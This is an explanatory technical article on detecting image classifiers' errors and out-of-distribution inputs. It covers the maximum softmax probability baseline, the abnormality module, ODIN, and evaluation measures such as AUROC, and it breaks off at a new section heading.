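# Out-of-Distribution Detection as Error Detection: From the Softmax Baseline (2017) to Learned Confidence (2018)

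## What does it mean to detect a classifier's errors?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several OOD detectors for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Each detector scores every picture, and a low score is a reason to distrust the classifier's answer.

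Work on detecting a classifier's errors was usually motivated by silent errors, wrong answers that nobody checks because their scores are high. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a person. Some recent networks still make such errors. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models*, an October 2026 comparison, tested three types of network that mark tumours in liver scans. In the scans where they failed completely, two of the types gave mean top probabilities of 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to flag the scans for review. The third gave about 0.98 while marking the wrong structure.

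Detecting a classifier's wrong answers is a different task from detecting pictures that come from an unfamiliar source. The tasks overlap, since classifiers often get unfamiliar pictures wrong, but a score can work well for one task and badly for the other.

### From logits to a threshold

A neural network classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, one per class, which the field calls logits. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for $N$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

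$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 2 and 1, their softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raising the first logit from 5 to 7 raises its probability to 0.991. The exponential function grows so fast that modest differences between logits produce near-certainty, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading softmax probabilities directly as confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

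Softmax probabilities sum to one over the classes in the training data, with no option for "none of these", so a digit classifier will label even a photograph of a chair as a digit. Such models are built on the assumption that test data will come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

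A confidence score is any number $g(x)$, computed for an input $x$, that should be high when the prediction deserves trust. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability that the softmax assigns to any class. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats it as the standard baseline. If $g(x)$ is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$, the system outputs its predicted class. Otherwise it withholds the answer and a person examines the input. This "reject option" goes back at least to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a system of this kind, in which the algorithm decides the mammograms it can assess with high certainty and refers the rest to a radiologist.

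### Four cases and two labels

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears. Four kinds of case can arise.

| Case | Example | Is the prediction wrong? | Is the input OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction on an in-distribution input | An ape, labelled "ape" | No | No |
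| Misclassification of an in-distribution input | A bear, labelled "ape" | Yes | No |
| Input under covariate shift | A blurred bear, or an ape of a breed absent from the training pictures | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Input of a new class | A meerkat, or a house number | Always | Yes |

A classifier can make errors on in-distribution inputs because the image doesn't show enough to determine its class or because the network fits the data poorly. Covariate shift, such as blur or a change of hospital scanner, alters the image, but its true class is still one the classifier can predict, so the prediction may still be correct. If the input belongs to a new class, the prediction cannot be correct because the true class is not among the options. "Failure" here covers both misclassifications and all predictions on new-class inputs.

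To test an error detector, one needs an error label for each input, equal to 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. This label depends on the classifier, since a stronger network may correctly classify an input that a weaker one got wrong, which changes the label from 1 to 0. An outlier label records only whether the input came from the training source or from somewhere else, so one can assign it before training any network, and it stays the same if the network is replaced.

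Jaeger and colleagues say that what counts as an outlier under covariate shift is highly subjective. Some researchers hold that a classifier should handle every covariate shift, so a detector should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees, arguing that some artefacts spoil an image so badly that the classification task no longer makes sense. It describes a continuum from harmless corruption to such artefacts, with no generally accepted cutoff. This dispute mostly doesn't affect the error label, because a prediction can be checked against the true class as long as the image still has one.

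An experiment on chest X-rays shows that detecting a change in a classifier's features is different from detecting an error. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two classifiers only along directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs of each classifier stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A monitor that compared batches of internal features raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor that compared batches of logits raised none. The feature monitor correctly detected that the features had changed, but no prediction had changed, so there was no new error to catch. These monitors judge batches rather than single pictures, but the same distinction between a difference and an error applies to a single picture.

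### The datasets

Outlier labels are also cheap. A researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, mixes its test pictures with pictures from another dataset, and already knows which is which. Salehi and colleagues contrast this with open-set recognition, where the unfamiliar pictures are usually classes held back from the same dataset. A handful of collections recur in the OOD literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, in colour and only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, cat and ship.
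- CIFAR-100 matches it in size and format but has 100 classes, which makes it much harder.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) shows the digits 0 to 9 on houses, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test pictures.
- TinyImageNet is a subset of the large ImageNet photograph collection, with 10,000 test pictures from 200 classes.
- LSUN contributes 10,000 test pictures of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, churches and kitchens.

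TinyImageNet and LSUN are usually the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) made two versions of each, one by shrinking every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and one by cutting out a random patch of that size. DeVries and Taylor (2018) used the same versions in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. Whether a dataset is OOD depends on the network's training data. CIFAR-10, for example, is in-distribution for a network trained on it but OOD for one trained on SVHN.

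### Ranking and calibration

A threshold uses only the order of the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring both the scores and the threshold doesn't change which pictures go to the human reviewer. An error detector's scores therefore only need to rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

Calibration is different from the ability to sort correct predictions from errors. A score is calibrated if, among predictions that score 0.8, about 80% are correct. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a score can have either property without the other. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and gives every picture a score of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. *Beyond ECE* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence in general. If all the correct predictions score 0.2 and all the errors score 0.1, the score separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Calibration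 matters when a doctor has to act on the number itself.

Repairing calibration therefore does little for error detection, which depends on how the scores rank the pictures. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. It can reorder pictures somewhat, because the top probability also depends on the other logits, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that it improves the ranking only modestly. According to the paper, larger gains need scores that use richer information than the classifier's own probabilities.

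### Measuring a ranking

For example, a classifier might receive six pictures. It labels three in-distribution pictures correctly, with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and misclassifies a fourth, with a score of 0.90. The other two pictures are OOD, with scores of 0.70 and 0.50.

The most common measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One group of pictures counts as positive and the other as negative. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positives that score above a threshold) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that do) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

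The error AUROC treats correct predictions as positives and misclassifications as negatives, which gives three pairs here. Two of the correct predictions' scores, 0.99 and 0.95, are higher than the misclassification's 0.90, and the third, 0.60, is lower, so the error AUROC is 2/3.

For the OOD AUROC, the positives are all four in-distribution pictures, including the misclassified one, and the negatives are the two OOD pictures. Only one of the eight pairs is in the wrong order, with the in-distribution picture at 0.60 and the OOD picture at 0.70, so the OOD AUROC is 7/8.

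Now suppose someone improves the score so that the misclassified picture gets 0.55 instead of 0.90. The error AUROC rises to a perfect 1. The OOD AUROC falls to 6/8, because the misclassified picture counts as one to keep and now sits below an OOD picture. (If the OOD pictures belong to new classes, their predictions are failures as well. Pooling them with the misclassification gives 7/9 for the original scores, and 8/9 after the change.)

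The error version of the test is now used beyond images. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies it to models that judge whether generated text contains a hallucination, and also reports the share of wrong judgements with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which is convenient but sometimes misleading. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that ROC plots can mislead when one group vastly outnumbers the other. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that got 169 of the 10,000 test pictures (1.69%) wrong. A threshold that caught 90% of these errors and flagged only 5% of the correct predictions would look excellent on an ROC plot, but only about 152 of the 644 flagged pictures, fewer than one in four,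 would be errors.

That last fraction is the precision, the share of flagged pictures that are errors. Recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the data, so an AUPR can't be interpreted without that base rate. On MNIST, a random detector gets 98% if correct predictions are the positives and 1.7% if errors are. For the four in-distribution pictures above, the same scores give an AUPR of about 0.92 with correct predictions as the positives and 0.50 with the misclassification as the positive, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 for a random detector.

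OOD papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. This is the share of OOD pictures that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution pictures pass. Lower is better. With only four in-distribution pictures, all four have to pass, so the threshold is 0.60. The OOD picture at 0.70 passes and the one at 0.50 does not, so the rate is 1/2.

This measure doesn't count the classifier's errors on in-distribution pictures. One of the networks that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 misclassified 22.37% of the test pictures. A threshold that keeps 95% of those pictures could have a false positive rate of zero. But it would reject only 5% of the test pictures, so even if every rejected picture were an error, about 18% of the accepted in-distribution answers would still be wrong.

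Real training methods can also improve one kind of measure while worsening the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. With MNIST as the unfamiliar source, the CutMix network had the better OOD AUROC and slightly better accuracy. But it did worse on AURC, a measure of the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all thresholds, when MSP ranked its predictions on CIFAR-100. This is only an illustration, because it compares one pair of networks and the OOD test used a different score from the error test. Still, better accuracy alone should have improved the AURC, so the worse result means that MSP was less able to separate the CutMix network's errors from its correct answers.

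## What did Hendrycks and Gimpel propose and test?

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2017, wanted classifiers to indicate when they are likely to be wrong. They wrote that classifiers tend to fail when the test data differ from the training data, often without any sign of error. They warned that a medical model's wrong diagnoses, if undetected, could also hold back later uses of machine learning in medicine.

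Hendrycks and Gimpel split the problem into two tasks, which they described as related. The first, error and success prediction, is predicting whether a trained classifier will label a particular test example correctly. The second, abnormality and normality detection, is what researchers now call OOD detection. They proposed one score for both tasks, along with standard datasets and measures, to give later researchers a baseline to improve on.

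### One score, two tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring each example by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which needs no retraining or extra data because the classifier already computes the softmax probabilities. To test error prediction, they ran a classifier on its test set and measured how well MSP separated correctly classified examples from misclassified ones. To test OOD detection, they replaced the misclassified examples with examples from another source.

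MSP looks like an odd choice, given the paper's own warning about softmax probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise (pixels drawn at random from a bell curve) to a CIFAR-10 classifier, its MSP averaged 98%. But a detector only needs the right order. The code that they released for MNIST, which survives with its output as notebook.community's *MNIST Softmax Stats*, gives the mean MSP for several kinds of input:

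| Input to the digit classifier | Mean MSP |
|---|---|
| Digits it classified correctly | 99.8% |
| Digits it misclassified | 84.8% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from other alphabets) | 86.6% |
| notMNIST (letters in printed typefaces) | 93.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 91.7% |

MSP can be a poor probability and still a useful ranking. The classifier's 92% confidence about which digit a patch of noise shows is unjustified, but correctly classified digits score so close to 100% that 92% is low by comparison. A random correctly classified digit outscores a random noise image 89% of the time. The printed letters got a higher average score than the digits that the classifier misread.

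The ranking on noise also holds only for mild noise. According to a comment in the code, detection fails if the noise is 100 times stronger, because it puts too much energy into the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered such inputs unrealistic.

They also tried a score that uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. It measures how far the softmax output is from a uniform one, in which every class is equally likely:

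$$D(x) = \log N + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the uniform distribution is zero when the output is uniform and $\log N$ when one class has all the probability. Using this divergence as the score instead of MSP made almost no difference. On MNIST, the error AUROC was 97.82% with the divergence and 97.83% with MSP.

### Results on errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error prediction on nine datasets, three of images and six of text. All numbers in the table are percentages. A random detector would get an AUPR for errors roughly equal to the test error.

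| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Test error | Error AUROC | AUPR for errors | Mean MSP when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit | 1.48 | 98 | 44 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | One of 10 objects | 5.77 | 93 | 46 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | One of 100 objects | 25.1 | 86 | 64 | 63 |
| IMDB film reviews | Positive or negative | 11.8 | 82 | 37 | 74 |
| 15 Newsgroups | Subject of a post | 7.31 | 89 | 42 | 53 |
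| Reuters 6 | Subject of a news story | 2.53 | 89 | 35 | 77 |
| Reuters 40 | Subject of a news story | 7.55 | 91 | 45 | 62 |
| Wall Street Journal | Part of speech of a word | 3.68 | 96 | 51 | 71 |
| Twitter | Part of speech of a word | 12.59 | 89 | 53 | 69 |

The results differ slightly between versions of the paper, and the table uses the version whose MNIST results match the released code. In another version, the AUROCs for detecting errors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 97, 93 and 87, and the AUPR for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 is 43, compared with a base of 5. The MNIST classifier with 169 errors and the 91% mean confidence on noise also come from that version.

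MSP's AUROC was at least good on every dataset, according to a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered but called debatable. On that scale, 80 to 90 is good and anything above 90 is excellent. This result held for quite different classifiers, from a deep residual network for the CIFAR pictures to a linear model that averages word vectors for the film reviews.

The AUPR is less encouraging. On CIFAR-10 it is 46, about eight times what a random detector would get, but slightly more than half of the flagged pictures are still false alarms, averaged over all levels of recall. When correct predictions are the positives instead, the AUPR on CIFAR-10 rounds to 100, against 94 for a random detector.

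Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that detection got worse as the image classifiers made more errors, and the AUROCs of 98, 93 and 86 follow that pattern. The text results don't, since Reuters 6 and Twitter have the same error AUROC even though the Twitter classifier was wrong about five times as often.

In all nine cases, the test examples came from the same source as the training data, so the error tests covered only ordinary misclassifications. They did not include failures caused by a change in the data, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had discussed at the start of their paper.

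### Results on unfamiliar inputs

For the OOD tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel added examples from another source to each classifier's own test set. The table below lists some of these tests. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows whether the added inputs could still belong to one of the classifier's classes.

| Training source | Unfamiliar source | OOD AUROC | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs | Could a prediction be right? |
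|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 94 | 79 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 84 | 98 | No |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 80 | 69 | No |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96 | 87 | No |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 84 | 94 | No |
| 15 Newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 65 | No |
| Reuters 40 | 12 other subjects | 95 | 47 | No |
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews of products | 95 | 61 | Yes |
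| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 80 | 81 | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 61 | 93 | Yes |

In the image tests, nearly all the out-of-distribution images belonged to classes the model hadn't been trained on, so detecting one also meant detecting a classification error. To avoid overlap with the training classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel used only 15 of the Omniglot alphabets in the MNIST test, because, according to a comment in the code on notebook.community, the others contain characters that look like digits.

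In the text tests, a newsgroup post on a subject outside the 15 that the classifier was trained on will certainly get a wrong label. But a camera review is still positive or negative, and a classifier trained on film reviews may well label it correctly. The test counts every such review as one to reject. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how often the classifier labeled these reviews correctly, so the AUROC of 95 doesn't show how many errors MSP would have caught.

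The weakest result, 61 for newswire against weblogs, has the same problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel explained that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and marked these examples as unusually close to the training data. On their scale, 61 is poor OOD detection. But if the tagger handled weblog words about as well as newspaper words, an error detector should give both similar scores. Without the tagger's accuracy on weblogs, one can't tell whether MSP missed many errors or there were few extra errors to find.

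They also tested speech recognition, with a recurrent network that turned recordings from the TIMIT corpus into sequences of phones, the basic sounds of speech. They did not test error detection here, because a predicted sequence is usually partly right and can be a few or many edits away from the true one. For the OOD test, they mixed in real background noise, such as that of a street or restaurant, at 30% of full volume. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's errors more than doubled.

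At most time steps, this kind of network outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence, whatever the recording, so Hendrycks and Gimpel excluded the blank's logit from the softmax when computing MSP. With this adjustment, the OOD AUROC was between 98 and 100 for all eight kinds of noise, and 85 for Chinese speech.

### Which test examples counted as "in"?

Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the in-distribution group in two different ways. When they define the OOD test, they include only the test examples that the classifier labelled correctly, but when they introduce the image experiments, they include all of the test examples. Under the narrower definition, the examples that the classifier mislabelled are in neither the in-distribution group nor the OOD group.

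The reported base rates show that Hendrycks and Gimpel left misclassified test images out of the CIFAR experiments. In-distribution images made up 32% of the mixture when SUN was added to CIFAR-10, and 27% when it was added to CIFAR-100. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so with the same SUN images the two shares would be equal if all test images were included. Leaving out the errors reduces the test sets to about 9,420 and 7,490 images. Mixed with 10,000 noise images, they would make up 49% and 43% of the total, which match the base rates reported for Gaussian noise.

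For MNIST, the code on notebook.community calculates the OOD AUROC both ways:

| Unfamiliar source | All digits | Correctly classified digits only | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 95.25 | 96.00 | 96 |
| notMNIST | 82.87 | 83.71 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 in black and white | 93.70 | 94.47 | 94 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.29 | 89.12 | 89 |
| Uniform noise | 97.89 | 98.63 | 99 |

Four of the five published values fit only the narrower definition. The value for the black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures fits both, but their AUPR with the OOD pictures as positives, published as 95, is 93.2 with all digits and 94.8 with only the correctly classified ones. So the published image results leave out the misclassified examples, and the sentence about using all test examples is wrong or at least loosely worded.

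How much this changes a result depends on the classifier's error rate. If $e$ is that rate, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{correct}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that a correctly classified example outscores an OOD example, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same chance for a misclassified one. The MNIST classifier made only 148 errors, so the two definitions differ by less than one point. On CIFAR-100, a quarter of the test pictures drop out. If MSP could not tell the misclassified CIFAR-100 pictures from SUN scenes at all, so that $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was 50, the published AUROC of 80 would fall to about 72.5 with all pictures included. That value of 50 is only an assumption, but it shows that one can't safely compare these OOD results with those of a paper that counts every test picture.

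Under the narrower definition, flagging an error neither lowers nor raises a detector's AUROC. In the earlier example with six pictures, lowering the misclassified picture's score reduced the OOD AUROC from 7/8 to 6/8. If only the three correctly classified pictures count as "in", the AUROC is 5/6 before and after.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel then asked whether a network contains information that MSP misses. They proposed the abnormality module, an extra part of the network that judges how normal an input looks, partly from how well the network can reconstruct it. The code for the digit version, available as notebook.community's *MNIST Abnormality Module*, works as follows.

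1. A classifier and a decoder train together on ordinary digits. The classifier has three hidden layers. The decoder takes the output of the second one, compresses it to 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the original 784 pixels from them. The training loss is 0.9 times the classification loss plus 0.1 times the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
2. Training of the classifier and decoder stops, and their weights stay fixed from then on.
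3. A new scoring network receives the squared reconstruction error at each pixel, the output of the second hidden layer, and the logits. It combines them into a single number between 0 and 1.
4. The scoring network trains to output 1 for clean digits and 0 for distorted ones. In each batch, about a third of the digits are clean and a third have Gaussian noise added. The rest are either blurred or turned by 90 degrees. (Zeros get noise instead of a turn, presumably because a zero on its side still looks like a zero.)

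The decoder was trained only on digits, so it should reconstruct other images badly, and the scoring network can detect the errors in the reconstruction. The labels in the last step record only whether an image was distorted, regardless of whether the classifier got it right.

On MNIST, the module raised the average OOD AUROC over five unfamiliar sources from 93 to 100. The largest gain, from 87 to 100, was on the printed letters of notMNIST. The perfect score on Gaussian noise is less impressive because noisy digits were among the training examples.

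In a harder test on speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a different TIMIT network, which labels one short frame of sound at a time, and trained its module on speech with artificial white, brown or pink noise. They then tested it on the recorded background noises, which were not in the module's training data, and on Chinese speech. The average OOD AUROC was 80 with MSP and 97 with the module. For restaurant noise, the hardest case for MSP, the AUROC rose from 68 to 95.

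But the noise hardly affected this classifier, which mislabelled 29.69% of the frames in the clean test set and an average of 30.43% of the distorted ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as the reason MSP detected the distortion poorly. They also counted it in the module's favour, since an input's unfamiliarity can matter in practice even if the network classifies it correctly.

The module would have been almost useless for catching errors here. If half the frames are clean, half are distorted, and a perfect OOD detector rejects every distorted one, the error rate among the accepted frames falls from 30.06% to 29.69%. The system discards half its answers, about 70% of which were correct, to improve its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

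Classification errors may also explain much of MSP's own AUROC of 68 on restaurant noise. Clean frames made up 41% of the mixture, the share expected if only the correctly labelled 70% counted as "in". If the noise changed no scores and MSP perfectly separated correct from incorrect predictions, a correctly classified clean frame would outscore all of the misclassified noisy frames and, on average, half of the others. The OOD AUROC would then be about 65, above the chance level of 50, even though the scores did not respond to the noise.

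On the earlier recurrent network, whose errors more than doubled with the same kinds of noise, MSP had an AUROC of 98 or more. So MSP reacted strongly to noise that confused the classifier and weakly to noise that didn't, as an error detector should. The comparison is loose, because one network transcribed whole recordings and the other labelled single frames.

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how well the module detects errors on familiar data, and the code on notebook.community measures error detection only for MSP and the divergence score. However, the code's output includes the module's OOD AUROC for all digits and for correctly classified digits, which is enough to estimate $A_{\text{wrong}}$ with the formula above. On Omniglot, these values are 99.50 and 99.59, and the classification error is 1.46%. By this estimate, a misclassified digit scored higher than an Omniglot character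 about 93% of the time. For MSP, the same calculation gives about 48%.

MSP scored the misclassified digits about the same as Omniglot characters, while the module mostly treated them as normal, which is reasonable because they are normal digits. But a threshold on the module's score that rejected most of the Omniglot characters would accept most of the classifier's mistakes. This estimate rests on only 146 misclassified digits, and the module may still rank them somewhat below the correctly classified ones. The module was the first method that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered as an improvement on MSP. It did better than MSP on unfamiliar inputs, but they never tested it on the classification errors that had motivated the paper.

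### Advice to later researchers

Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that others would test new detectors on a variety of tasks and network types. They suggested MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB and tweets as a basic set, because results from images alone may not carry over to other kinds of data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked researchers to report the underlying classifier's accuracy along with AUROC and AUPR. If a classifier is always wrong, every example that a detector flags is an error, so even a random detector gets a perfect AUPR for errors. Their results include a less extreme case. CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPR for errors of the nine datasets, at 64, largely because a quarter of the classifier's predictions on it are wrong, even though its AUROC is the second lowest.

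Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that, because networks improve, researchers should choose their own datasets and classifiers and compare a new detector with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from those same classifiers. They did not want their published numbers to become a fixed target. They also did not ask researchers to test every new score on both misclassification detection and out-of-distribution detection.

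Later researchers came to know MSP mainly as an OOD detector. Salehi and colleagues, including Hendrycks, list it under OOD detection in a table of notable methods and call it an "outlier detection metric". Newer scores have beaten it at that task, including on text. *Newsgroups 20*, a benchmark from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, compares seven scores on a text classifier and averages the results over three unfamiliar datasets. MSP has an OOD AUROC of 80.5, the second lowest. The largest logit, taken before the softmax, gets 87.9, and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, gets 88.4. The benchmark does not report how well the scores detect errors on the newsgroup posts themselves.

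## How did ODIN and Lee's training method change the test?

Two groups presented methods at ICLR 2018 that were meant to beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN ("Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks"), which changes how the score is computed from a trained network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, changed the training itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel had set two tasks, predicting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Both groups focused on the second and covered error prediction only in their appendices.

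Both introductions still start from overconfidence. Liang and colleagues wrote that people who deploy a network often have little control over the data it will receive, and that networks make confident predictions even on unrecognisable or irrelevant pictures. They concluded that a classifier needs to account for uncertainty when given new kinds of input. Lee and colleagues began with the 91% average confidence on random noise, and warned that someone could easily break into a system unlocked by gaze and iris detection. They then described overconfidence as "highly related" to OOD detection, and from there addressed the problem of determining whether an input comes from the training distribution.

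Liang and colleagues explained why they left the labels aside. They wrote that classifying familiar images correctly is equally important but "can be easily done" by running the original image through the network once the detector accepts it. The network then gives the image the same label it would have given without a detector, so every misclassification of an accepted image remains.

### How ODIN computes its score

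ODIN works on any trained classifier and leaves its weights alone. Its first ingredient is temperature scaling, borrowed from calibration. At temperature $T$, the probability of class $i$ becomes

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. ODIN also makes a tiny change to the picture. The procedure has four steps.

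1. Run the picture $x$ through the network and note the predicted class $\hat y$.
2. For every pixel, work out whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the probability of $\hat y$.
3. Shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability: $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right)$.
4. Run the changed picture $\tilde x$ through the network. Its largest probability at temperature $T$ is the score. If the score is above a threshold $\delta$, treat the picture as in-distribution, and otherwise as OOD.

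ODIN changes each pixel slightly to raise the probability of the class the network predicts. This reverses a known attack, in which slight pixel changes can make a network err by lowering the probability of the true class. Because ODIN uses the predicted class, it doesn't need to know the true class, and it raises the predicted class's probability whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The shift helps because some pictures respond to it more than others. For a small $\varepsilon$,

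$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T)\rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the score's sensitivity to each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 pictures than for most unfamiliar ones, even among pictures with the same score. The shift therefore raises the scores of familiar pictures more, which widens the gap. In this analysis, the researchers compared datasets with each other, not correctly labelled pictures with mislabelled ones.

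### Choosing the settings

Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the largest $\varepsilon$ shifts a pixel by about one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. They kept the combination with the lowest false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, then tested it on the remaining images. The tuning therefore used labels marking which images were outliers, but none marking which predictions were wrong.

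Tuning ODIN also exposed the detector to examples from each OOD dataset before it was tested on that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticized the original method for using a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, and proposed a way to choose $\varepsilon$ without OOD data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison across many pairs of datasets, ODIN did better when tuned on OOD examples.

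In ODIN's original experiments, tuning on the test outliers in advance usually gave little advantage. For a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier ones in its block) trained on CIFAR-10, settings tuned on noise accepted 7.5% of shrunken TinyImageNet pictures as in-distribution. Settings tuned on TinyImageNet itself gave the same rate. Only tuning on LSUN crops raised it, to 14.9%, which was still far below MSP's 40.7%.

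That exception also helps separate the effects of ODIN's temperature scaling and pixel shift. For LSUN crops, the best settings were a temperature of 1,000 and no pixel shift. Temperature alone therefore seems to have brought the rate from 40.7% down to about 15%, and the shift brought it down by about another 7 points. This fits Salehi and colleagues' view that temperature scaling generally contributes more than the shift. On the harder tests in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), ODIN did not outperform temperature scaling alone.

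### Results on unfamiliar pictures

The table shows results for the DenseNet, all in percent, with false positive rates at a 95% true positive rate.

| Training data | Unfamiliar source | False positives, MSP | False positives, ODIN | OOD AUROC, MSP | OOD AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 | 7.5 | 94.1 | 98.5 |
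| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 | 83.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |

Liang and colleagues report in their abstract that ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, which removes 88% of MSP's false positives. On CIFAR-100, the rates fell by more percentage points because they started so high, but ODIN still accepted many more out-of-distribution images. When those images were shrunken TinyImageNet pictures, it removed less than half of the false positives.

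ODIN hardly helped when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the training pictures. In the last row, Liang and colleagues trained the network on 80 of the 100 classes and used the other 20 as the unfamiliar source. The tuning then picked a temperature of 1 and a very small shift, which make ODIN almost the same as plain MSP. In their example, the network's outputs for a red pepper, from one of the 20 held-back classes, looked much like its outputs for an apple, one of the classes it knew. Misclassified test pictures are even closer to the training data, since they come from the same source.

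A more accurate classifier did not make ODIN a better detector either. Liang and colleagues also tested a Wide ResNet, which mislabelled 3.71% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, while the DenseNet mislabelled 4.81%. With ODIN, the Wide ResNet let through 23.4% of the TinyImageNet crops, more than five times the DenseNet's rate.

### What a high temperature does to the ranking

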